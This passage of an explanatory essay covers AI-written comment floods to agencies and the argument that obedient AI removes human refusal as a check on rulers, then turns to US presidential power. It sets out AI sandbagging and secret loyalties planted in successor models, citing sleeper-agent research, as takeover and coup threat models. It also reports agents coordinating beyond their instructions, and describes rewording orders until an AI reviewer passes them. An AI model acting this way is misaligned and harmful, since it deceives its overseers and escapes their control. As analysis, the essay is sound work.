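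The reply rate for machine-written letters was only about two percentage points lower than for human-written ones. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, GPT-3's rate was slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, its rate was about four points lower. Some letters contained clues that a machine had written them. One came from "Rebecca Johnson", a single father, and a legislator's office wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

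GPT-3 is now six years old, and a current model would rarely make that mistake. But legislators in 2020 had little reason to suspect a machine, and their offices may be warier today. The experiment also measured replies, which an aide can send without the legislator changing a vote. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a civic group, told Gothamist that legislators spend more time reaching people on social media than writing letters.

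### Campaigns that reached real decisions

In the best-documented American case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules in June 2025 that would add a fee to gas-powered water heaters and furnaces. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but this time it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. When staff contacted a small sample of the senders, at least three said they had not written to the board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

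Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he said this in a sponsored interview that also advertised his own work. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that nobody has established where the campaign used AI. Some of the opposition was genuine. The gas utility SoCalGas had objected under its own name eight months earlier in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), arguing that residents would have to replace about 10 million appliances. One board member who voted no cited the cost to households. Still, two changed votes would have reversed the result, and even 20,000 genuine emails would have represented about one resident in 850.

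The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes a Bay Area campaign that used another platform, Speak4, to send dozens of comments against clean-air rules. Ten residents said they had not sent the messages sent in their names. In North Carolina, some people denied sending emails that a CiviClick campaign submitted to support a gas pipeline. The article calls for criminal investigations.

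British officials caught a much larger campaign in the government's October 2023 consultation on tobacco and vaping. The health department excluded 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, these had arrived rapidly from a small cluster of internet addresses, with heavily duplicated wording, and all but two chose the same option opposing restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the valid respondents, 79.6 percent supported restrictions. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19 percent. A ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025.

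The repeated text and multiple-choice answers could have been produced without a language model, although press reports called the senders AI bots. In a 2026 study of the case, researchers at Edinburgh and Bath could not establish who organised the campaign or exactly what it was for (Tobacco Reporter, *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation*, 2026).

None of these campaigns clearly involved an AI swarm, which could have been harder to detect. The Californian staff uncovered the false emails by writing to the people whose names were on them. An AI persona with its own email account could have replied, confirmed that it had written the email, and added invented personal details.

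There is less evidence on petitions. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, argues that AI makes citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent by drafting the law, finding likely signatories and directing volunteers. His main example in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) is an imagined campaign set in 2029.

### Who reads 100,000 letters

If an agency receives 100,000 differently worded comments and an official spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 8,300 hours. That is four to five years for one full-time employee, at 1,800 to 2,080 hours a year. Copies take far less time, and an official could have dealt with eight million of the net neutrality comments by reading seven texts. A language model removes this shortcut because it can word every letter differently at almost no cost.

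Real dockets can be larger. KJZZ's *More than a million responses were sent to the government* (2026) reports that more than a million people commented in 2026 on a plan to repeal the Roadless Rule, which protects undeveloped national forest land. The Forest Service had published about 400,000 of the comments, and those would take 16 to 19 staff-years at the same pace.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result a "congested bureaucracy". Each group gains by sending more, since its rivals are doing the same, but everyone then waits in a longer queue. The researchers expect agencies to respond with complicated forms, paid priority channels or a narrower duty to reply, measures that favour people with lawyers. Safer language models would not prevent the congestion, because the queue could form even if every letter were honest and polite.

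Their other threat, an "epistemic flood", is that verifying a claim now takes far more work than producing a plausible one. In January 2024, calls with a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their votes for November, and tracing the calls took a multi-state investigation. Similarly, if a comment on a technical rule cited 20 studies, three of which didn't exist, an official would have to look up all 20 to find out.

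Agencies can also use AI to read submissions. The British government built a tool called Consult, which groups responses by theme. In its first live trial, it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and officials also read every response. The tool and the human reviewers agreed most of the time, and their differences barely altered the ranking of themes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. The department says manual analysis of consultation responses takes 75,000 staff days and costs £20 million a year.

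A ranking of themes can be accurate and still leave out an important comment. A filter might pass 2,000 of the 100,000 comments to officials, who could read them in about 170 hours. If 500 of all the comments each raise a new legal or technical point, and the filter misses one in ten of those, officials never see 50 points, and nobody knows which ones. Someone also has to define what counts as a useful comment. A definition that rewards citations and formal prose would favour a trade association over a tenant describing her broken boiler, and a campaign that learned the definition could write to match it. The filter's instructions would then determine whose comments officials read, and commenters may never see those instructions.

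### Help for people without lobbyists

Large companies could always pay someone to write a good letter, so cheap machine writing should most help the people who could not, such as a tenant who is unsure which agency to contact or an immigrant who writes poor English. Despite their worries, Kreps and Kriner accept that a chatbot could strengthen civic engagement by helping people draft letters and deal with a complicated bureaucracy.

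In *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, Chen (2026) writes that ordinary people using AI caused a steep rise in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. The article is a brief news item, though, and a rise in complaints doesn't by itself show who wrote them. In the summer of 2026, scientific societies gave their members online tools for commenting on a White House proposal to put political appointees in charge of reviewing research grants. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to classify about 51,000 of the comments and found that 94 percent opposed the plan. Only 16 percent were form letters, so they concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots.

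That inference will become less reliable. The method groups letters with nearly identical text, so if a campaign varied every letter, they would appear to come from thousands of unconnected citizens. Even when each sender is genuine, an agency can no longer tell from a polished letter how much its sender knows or cares.

Tools that help people write comments can also steer what they say. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, by an anti-smoking group, describes a tool that offered users eleven points to make, only one of which favoured stricter rules. At least 50 of the resulting submissions contained points against stricter rules that the tool had put in without the sender choosing them, so real people sent in some opinions that were not their own. Agents will help people be heard only if they write what those people mean and the government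 agency does not simply reward whoever sends the most comments.

### Checking names, weighing reasons, drawing lots

The simplest identity check would be an email asking each sender to confirm the comment. It would have stopped much of the impersonation reported in California, but not a persona that controls its own address. Proof of personhood would be harder to evade, but it would raise the same privacy and access problems as it does on social media. It also wouldn't solve the problem of effort, since thousands of verified people could each submit a letter that took them ten seconds. Suspicion can also discredit genuine comments. When 18,480 people answered a European consultation on tobacco taxes, the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman dismissed the opponents as corporate sock puppets. The Critic replied that people answer when a policy affects their daily lives, and that a 2018 consultation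 on clock changes had drawn 4.6 million responses without a conspiracy.

Agencies could instead weigh the reasons in comments and ignore the count. US law already allows this. As Marcum and Paine note, it does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought and attributes it to a misunderstanding of the process's purpose. An agency looking for facts and arguments gains nothing from extra copies of a weak argument.

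The official comment count was unreliable anyway. Until September 2026, the form on regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file say they represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. Reporters said the research grants proposal had received 500,000 comments, but the true figure was just over 164,000, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026).

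Judging comments by their reasons rather than their number protects a technical agency better than an elected board. Politicians are supposed to care how many people object, and a rule against considering numbers would also make them ignore real majorities. Nor would it reduce the reading, because officials have to read a letter to find out that it repeats an old argument.

Randomly chosen citizen panels let a government learn what the public thinks without counting letters. The government draws names, checks that those people exist, and gives them time to hear evidence and deliberate. Because the panel accepts no volunteers, a swarm cannot sign up its personas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues still want proof of personhood behind the draw, although checking 100 people in person is much easier than checking 100,000 online. Panels cost too much to convene for every rule, and whoever chooses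 the briefing papers can bias the result. A hundred random residents are also unlikely to include an engineer who knows that a proposed furnace standard won't work, so an agency with a panel would still need to read public comments.

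## The argument that obedient AI removes a brake on rulers

However many fake letters a swarm sends, an official still decides what to do about them. AI could also take over the official's job, and in early 2025 several writers warned that this would free rulers from people who might refuse them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler needs many people to carry out orders, from soldiers to benefits clerks.
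2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or disclose an order they think is wrong.
3. AI agents will be able to do these people's work.
4. Whoever builds or runs the agents can make them obey one person.
5. A ruler who replaces the people with such agents therefore escapes the brake that their refusals provided.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) compares a heavily automated state to one that lives on income from natural resources. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes tends to give them less attention, and one that doesn't need their work might do the same. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (9 February 2025), Salvaggio objected to treating a bureaucracy as a machine for producing services. He wrote that officials also debate and negotiate, and that a government loses this when it automates their jobs.

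*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), published in *The Atlantic*, makes the most direct case that obedient AI would remove a brake on rulers. It responded to reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to replace federal staff with machines. A new president's order has little effect until public servants change what they do, and career staff, whom Schneier and Sanders call "ballast", usually outlast presidents. Laws always leave some room for judgment, which is currently shared among thousands of people. If AI agents did the work, whoever controlled their instructions could redirect a welfare programme towards one group with "a single prompt change". Schneier and Sanders accept that the same speed could help a new government do what its voters asked for. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has since applied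 the argument to the American presidency.

### Three ways to do without people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of the threat. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors, each of which means a plotter has to win over fewer people.

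Singular loyalty means an AI workforce obeys one person or office above the law and everyone else. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because courts, legislators and the press would push for systems that follow the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but, in the rush, don't settle which takes priority. Nobody intends to build an army for a coup, but the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

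Deciding whether an agent should put laws, instructions or moral norms first would be hard even without time pressure, because they often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. An agent may also see too little of a plan to judge it. If developers make it very cautious, it will refuse a lot of ordinary work, and officials will want a more compliant one.

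An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the person most likely to create one. He could replace his engineers with AI that obeys him and order it to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of models. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and an army might eventually buy one. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover. It might become much harder to find if the company hiding the loyalty had better AI than the auditors.

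The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control capabilities that nobody else has. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies at the frontier, or a government could merge the leading companies into a single project for security reasons. Inside the project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models, until only senior leaders had access. These leaders could then threaten a government from outside, without replacing any of its officials.

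The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive with openly obedient AI can use it to build secret loyalties into models. Those models can then deliberately perform worse for everyone else, which in practice gives him exclusive access to their full ability.

### From loyal machines to a coup

Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI. A leader could give the order to robots designed to obey him, somebody outside the chain of command could activate a secret loyalty built into the robots, or a group with superior hacking ability could seize them. These three routes require an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, though not for everything. In past coups, a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The fourth route is to build a new force in secret. That has always been nearly impossible because it takes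 too many workers for too long, but AI might design and manufacture the weapons without them.

Backsliding is slower. An elected leader stays inside the political system and removes the checks on his power one at a time. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully and selectively, for instance by prosecuting an opponent's every minor offence. He could also replace employees who might refuse orders or talk to the press. Forethought is most worried about such replacements in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In its scenario, a president with sole use of superhuman political advice wins landslides, harasses his opponents through the courts, stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers, and dissolves the legislature when nobody can stop him any longer.

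These scenarios are invented, and Forethought does not assign probabilities to them. A robot army would require technology that may be a long way off, but replacing reluctant officials and enforcing the law selectively would require much less advanced technology.

Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models this less dramatic version mathematically. In the model, a democratic government under pressure to save money automates its administration. Its successor is autocratic with probability δ and inherits whatever the government built. Because the AI's output is uncertain, the agency has to check it with stable tests that either pass an action or flag it for review. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface".

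Stable tests help auditors catch officials who break the rules, but they also let a later president learn what will pass. If he wanted a regulator to harass his opponents, he would have to persuade many human officers to twist the rules and give matching reasons, and any of them might leak. With an inherited AI reviewer, his appointees can submit a case, see what it flags and reword the file until it passes. In the model, once the system deters blatant violations, making it more standardised and easier to audit can raise the risk of abuse. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and Peterson does not recommend giving up audits, but it means that a ruler could misuse even an AI that refuses every violation it detects.

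### Fifty officials or fifty copies

Simple arithmetic shows why replacing many people with one model could matter so much. Suppose an order needs 50 officials, any of whom can stop it, and each refuses with probability 5 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

If an order must be obeyed by 50 officials who decide independently, and each is 95 percent likely to obey, the order gets through 7.7 percent of the time. If 50 copies of one AI model replace those officials, and the model is also 95 percent likely to obey but its copies always decide alike, the order gets through 95 percent of the time.

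On average, 2.5 of the 50 refuse an order, whether they are human officials or copies. But the officials' refusals are spread across different orders, so most orders are refused by at least one official, while the copies all refuse one order in 20 and all accept the rest. The difference arises because the officials decide independently, and it shrinks or disappears if the assumptions about them change.

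| Who carries out the order | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|
| 50 independent officials, each able to stop it | 7.7% |
| The same officials, if the ruler can replace each refuser once | 88% |
| The same officials, if any 45 of the 50 are enough | 96% |
| 50 officials who all copy the first one's decision | 95% |
| 50 copies of one model | 95% |
| Five models that decide independently, ten copies of each | 77% |

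Replacing a refuser makes a large difference because the order then fails only if two people in a row refuse the same job. The table ignores the time dismissals take and the attention they attract. But a ruler may not need to dismiss anyone, because the people most likely to refuse may leave on their own. For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2022), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed Brazilian public servants under a president whom many people thought lacked democratic legitimacy. The officials most committed to public service were the most likely to object to policies against the public interest, or to sabotage them. They were also the most likely to look for a way to leave, which over time gives such a leader "a freer hand".

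Many orders don't need everyone's cooperation. During Yoon's martial law, one army corps sent no troops, but others did. If an order needs only 45 of 50 officials to comply, up to five refusals won't stop it, and the human officials let slightly more orders through than the copies do.

Officials also have choices between obeying and refusing. O'Leary (2017), in *The New Guerrilla Government*, uses the term "guerrilla government" for public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, openly or not. An official who loses a file for a week delays the order, which may give a court time to act. Another may comply and then call a journalist. If each of the 50 had a 1 percent chance of disclosing the order, it would become public 39 percent of the time. An AI agent would disclose the order only if someone had built the agent to do so or the agent had malfunctioned.

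Officials watch what their colleagues do. If 50 officials all follow the first one to act, the outcome depends on a single decision, as it would with 50 copies of the same AI. Conformity can also spread refusal, since a clerk who sees a colleague refuse may find it easier to refuse too.

### How often people refuse

Nobody has measured the 5 percent. The nearest evidence is a survey of 818 active-duty American service members by UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab, which found that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders (UMass Amherst, 2025). Understanding that duty doesn't mean they would act on it. *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (Asia Times, 2025) reports that just over 40 percent named specific orders they would feel compelled to disobey. The most common answer, from 26 percent, was harming civilians.

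In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty* explains that the military conditions troops to obey and doesn't train them in the finer points of law, yet courts can punish them for following a manifestly unlawful order. The orders in a slow erosion of democracy would also be harder to recognise. A soldier can recognise an order to shoot a civilian, but a clerk told to audit a list of charities may not know that they all criticised the president.

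Human officials have often carried out abuses, too. *Beware of Government by AI*, by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, recounts how Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts between 2015 and 2019. Software raised the debts, but the people running the department did not stop it for years. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) puts much of the blame on the automation, which treated each debt as correct, made it nearly impossible for poor people to challenge one, and so kept ministers from seeing the harm. On this account, a bureaucracy working by hand would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. That is plausible but impossible to check, and many governments have ignored complaints made on paper.

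The argument about AI requires people to refuse orders only often enough to make rulers cautious. A president who thinks there is a small chance that someone will expose an illegal plan may never give the order, and a survey of refusals would miss that case because there was no order to refuse.

### Officials who obstruct elected leaders

Officials who can refuse a tyrant's orders can also stop an elected government from doing what it promised. In *The Problem of the Mad King*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama starts from the conventional view that politicians carry the voters' mandate and officials have a duty to execute it. Real officials have always been less cooperative than that. Chinese emperors who could not control their bureaucrats relied on palace eunuchs instead, then had to create an office to control the eunuchs. James Sherk, an official in Donald Trump's first administration,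 collected cases of federal employees who defied their political superiors. Fukuyama finds most of them trivial, such as lawyers who failed to write briefs on time. But he accepts that officials sometimes resist to hide incompetence or corruption, and that government could not function if subordinates routinely defied legitimate orders. He also thinks that making officials easier to dismiss could help a leader who sincerely wanted better administration.

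Fukuyama defends officials' resistance to politicians for two reasons. Officials usually know more than the politicians who arrive to direct them, including about what is illegal, and their reluctance to change keeps rules predictable and preserves expertise that would take years to rebuild. These reasons don't settle how far officials may go in resisting. No official has to commit a crime on orders, but Fukuyama asks whether officials must support a leader who wrongly announces that a hurricane is about to hit a region.

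He thinks the usual theory breaks down when the elected leader is himself the threat to the constitution. His example is General Mark Milley, the senior American military officer at the end of Trump's first term, who feared that the president would misuse the armed forces to stay in power. Milley consulted other senior officials and called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States would not start hostilities. Trump called this treason. Milley said he had sworn an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. People who share Milley's view of the danger think he successfully checked the president's power, while others think he was an unelected general conducting his own foreign policy.

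In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Virginia law professor Michael Livermore defends resistance by officials even in ordinary times, arguing that liberal democracy depends on friction. Officials argue, demand reasons and slow down decisions they oppose, which gives people time to notice a hasty or tyrannical one. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms support human institutions, and "algoarchy" for government in which they have replaced every place where someone could push back. To prevent an algoarchy, the humans in the loop would need colleagues to argue with and a realistic chance of winning, which isolated workers clicking "approve" would not have.

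Livermore concedes that some jobs may suit automation. Albania plans to have an AI system choose the winners of public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, and he thinks this may be defensible given the country's problems with corruption. He still sees a drawback, because officials can also use contracts to bring newer communities into politics and build alliances against the ruling coalition. An auditor might have trouble telling that from favouritism. The power to delay can also hurt ordinary people, since a caseworker who can slow an unjust cut to a disabled woman's benefits can also be slow to pay her what she is owed.

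Losing human resistance does not always harm democracy. If AI agents promptly carried out every lawful order and refused unlawful ones, an elected government would get more done and a would-be dictator would get less done. The argument for alarm rests on the assumption that agents would carry out unlawful orders too.

### Whether the ruler still depends on someone

Replacing every official with AI would be difficult. In War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer*, a former Pentagon staff officer writes that his colleagues still draw charts, write papers and coordinate between offices much as their predecessors did in 1956. He is confident that AI could take over a good deal of this work, but thinks it is least suited to ambiguous assignments, where someone has to decide what the problem is. Officials may also have the most room to object in those jobs. A ruler could therefore automate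 thousands of routine posts and still face resistance from the few people whose judgment he needs.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky objects in Hegemon's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that even full automation might only change which people a ruler depends on. He agrees that AI tempts autocrats because it seems to end the loyalty–competence trade-off, the choice between able subordinates who might turn on them and loyal ones who perform badly. But engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and a ruler cannot judge their work. The engineers could delay a warning by a few hours or help a rival. Countries that can't build advanced AI would depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them.

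This exposes a gap in the argument's last step, which assumes that no new group becomes indispensable, but it reassures citizens less than it reassures the ruler's rivals. If an order needs five engineers who each have a 5 percent chance of refusing, it is carried out 77 percent of the time, ten times as often as an order that needs 50 such officials. A ruler can also pay five people extremely well. The disagreement with Forethought is partly about timing. Gunitsky expects AI to need human maintenance for the foreseeable future, while Forethought imagines AI that can also do the engineers' work.

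A ruler might also lose control to the AI system itself. According to *The Chancellor Trap*, an AI that chooses which reports to pass on and drafts the replies can end up making the decisions, while the person nominally in charge signs them. The AI would follow all of the ruler's instructions, but it would also have shaped what he knew when he gave them. He would lose power without any of it returning to voters or courts.

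### Disobedience by accident

Present-day AI agents are not perfectly obedient. CBS News reported that OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another in July 2026 in ways that went beyond their instructions. Such unreliability might seem to restrain a dictator as the conscience of human subordinates would, because he could not trust the agents to obey him either.

Refusals protect people only if they depend on what the order is. Suppose a government gives its agents 1,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the agents disobey 5 percent at random. They will fail to carry out about 50 orders, of which 49 or 50 will be lawful ones, such as paying a pension or obeying a court. They will carry out nine or ten of the unlawful orders. An official who recognised and refused even half of the unlawful orders would stop five of them and still pay the pensions.

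She could also explain herself. When the Korean colonel refused the helicopters, he had a reason that his superiors, and later a court, could examine. An agent that goes beyond its instructions because of a flaw in its training or setup has no comparable reason to offer, and it may do something worse than the order it ignored. Its developers will rightly try to fix the flaw, but if they can't distinguish it from a principled refusal, they may remove both. A ruler would also have an interest in calling every refusal a malfunction.

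### AI that refuses a tyrant

If developers can build in obedience, they can presumably also build in principled refusal. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that this may be the only safeguard that survives automation. He agrees that whoever commands AI soldiers could stage a coup. Requiring several leaders to approve each order would not solve this, because the president, the Speaker and the military chiefs could agree to share power among themselves. Every military order could instead require approval from a majority of voters, each using a personal digital key. That might work, but Alexander doubts that anyone would do it. He would align the AI soldiers to democracy, so that they would refuse to carry out a coup whoever ordered it.

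The arithmetic partly supports this hope. Copies that all decide alike are dangerous when they are likely to obey, but if they refused an unlawful order 93 percent of the time, it would get through 7 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the 50 independent officials. A ruler also couldn't pressure the copies by threatening their jobs or families. However, the ruler's staff could test many versions of an order in private, as in Peterson's model. If ten rewordings each had an independent 7 percent chance of acceptance, at least one would succeed about 52 percent of the time. A human official might become suspicious by the third request, but an agent that kept no record of earlier attempts would treat each one as the first.

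At least one AI developer, Anthropic, shares the worry about obedient AI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate ruler needs, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. Helping with the most flagrant seizures of power is on a short list of things Claude must never do. Separate testing is needed to establish whether Claude meets these aims.

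Someone also has to choose the AI's values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a comment in the *California Law Review*, notes that people normally reserve conscientious objection for those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. In this case, a company wrote the AI's conscience. Lawfare published a related objection to calling the document a "constitution". A political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and it is not clear where a company would get the authority to write one. The company can also revise the document, whereas a soldier's beliefs don't change when his employer rewrites a text. A University of Oxford commentary points out that the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version never uses the term "human rights", although it covers some of the same ground.

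Alexander admits that his proposal would itself hand control to AI. He replies that democracies already depend on what their soldiers believe, and that the new arrangement would differ mainly in being more final. But soldiers come from many families, regions and parties, and they disagree. If a model wrongly classified an elected government's lawful order as a seizure of power, every copy would refuse it at the same time. A minister can argue with 50 stubborn officials, overrule some and replace others, but if they were 50 copies of a model, she would have to ask the developer to change it. A developer able to do that could also change the model for a dictator.

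## AI in the United States executive branch

An official who refuses an order restrains a leader much less if the leader can dismiss her the same day. American presidents claim the right to dismiss officials under the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president controls the whole executive branch because Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person. On the strictest version, every official who uses any of that power does so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to direct and dismiss all of them. The Supreme Court accepted much of this theory in June 2026. One person still cannot supervise more than two million employees, but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove that practical limit.

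### How far the power to dismiss reaches

Congress debated in 1789 whether the president alone should be able to remove department heads, as James Madison proposed. The Supreme Court sided with presidents in 1926, in a case about a postmaster whom Woodrow Wilson had fired. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates business, from dismissal without good cause. According to *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, young lawyers in the Reagan administration developed the modern theory. Two of them, John Roberts and Samuel Alito, now sit on the Supreme Court.

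In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials answer to the president only if he can fire them, and that the president in turn answers to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the majority had turned the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

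The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception for now. On the same day, the court ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in her job while her own case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that decision as upholding the governors' job protection. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower finding, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Other boards have probably lost the protection. In October the court declined to hear a challenge from a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left her removal in place, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

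Roberts wrote that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", but he did not say which ranks count as "subordinates", so the position of ordinary civil servants is unsettled. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) argues that the only defensible reading covers only officials at the top of agencies. He worries that the administration will use the wording against everyone else, including clerks who decide disability claims.

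The first judge to consider the point after *Slaughter* agreed with Bednar's reading. The case concerned Mary Comans, who lost her job as chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency in February 2025. The judge held that Congress may still restrict the dismissal of officials who work under a department head. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, think the Supreme Court may soon take up the issue. They also write that challenging a dismissal is difficult in practice, because an employee must usually appeal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now remove at will. The board's two remaining members have already decided that they cannot hear cases from anyone an agency can characterise as an "inferior officer", a rank that includes immigration judges. Some employees have gone straight to court instead,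 and in December 2026 a judge let one fired immigration judge's challenge proceed, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*.

An order that Trump signed on 3 June 2026 also moved about 8,000 senior career posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders he can in effect dismiss at will. Officials had earlier expected to move 50,000. Government Executive's *Trump signs order moving thousands of federal employees into Schedule F* (2026) lists division heads, chief information officers, grant managers and people who help write regulations among those affected. Staff in these posts can no longer appeal to the merit board, and if they report wrongdoing, their own agency investigates the complaint. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said the change would strengthen "democratic responsiveness".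 Its director, Scott Kupor, said that there were no loyalty tests and that the aim was to remove people whose politics made them unwilling to carry out lawful orders.

### Why firing people was never enough

A president can fire an official for a decision only after finding out about it. Suppose two million employees each make one decision a day that the president might care about, and he spends ten hours a day reviewing these decisions at one minute each. He would review 600 a day, or about one in 3,300.

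Most executive branch employees work from general instructions that pass through several layers of managers. Some deliberately resist the president, but many do not know what he would want. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) cites Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein, a former junior Justice Department lawyer, concludes that the real constraint on presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". On that view, *Slaughter* matters less than technology that could let the president see what his employees are doing and let them know what he wants.

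### Four ways to enlarge presidential power

Rozenshtein set out that argument in a lecture at the University of Toledo on 23 October 2025. He described five mechanisms that could work with today's AI tools or those he expected within a few years. Four of them would let the executive branch do more than it can now.

Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, and Rozenshtein says the main limit on emergency power has been that emergencies end. If foreign attackers can use AI to threaten power grids and banks at any time, a president has a permanent reason to use emergency powers, and the monitoring systems he installs in one crisis will still be running in the next. But Rozenshtein also counts more than 40 national emergencies already in force, so presidents evidently could make emergencies last without AI.

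Another is full enforcement. Police and prosecutors have never had the staff to pursue every offence, and Congress set penalties with that in mind. A $1,000 fine that reaches one offender in 100 costs $10 per offence on average. If software detects every case, the average rises to $1,000 without Congress changing the law. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every visa overstay and orders enforcement against each person. A president could claim that his duty to execute the laws requires such a system. Rozenshtein concedes that treating identical offences alike might be fairer than leaving them to individual officers' judgment. That benefit disappears if a president uses the system selectively, which is the danger Forethought emphasised.

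The government could also dominate public information. The First Amendment does not limit what the government itself says, and until now the cost of staff limited how much it could say. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a scandal breaks in 2027 and a presidential AI system sends each citizen a different defence of the president, with false crime statistics in some of the messages. This would be a state-run swarm. The 2026 midterms suggest that volume alone might achieve little, but a president already has an audience, and in the scenario he also persuades platforms to show less about the investigation.

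In national security, secrecy makes AI even harder to understand. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, for a system whose workings nobody can fully explain inside an agency that may not disclose what it does. His example is a military AI that detects an intrusion into the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables a foreign army's networks three minutes later. Congress learns of it from the news, but the president learns of it only at breakfast, so in this example the power has gone to whoever wrote the system's standing instructions. Secrecy and speed weaken oversight of the executive branch without necessarily strengthening the president's control over it.

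### A model of what the president wants

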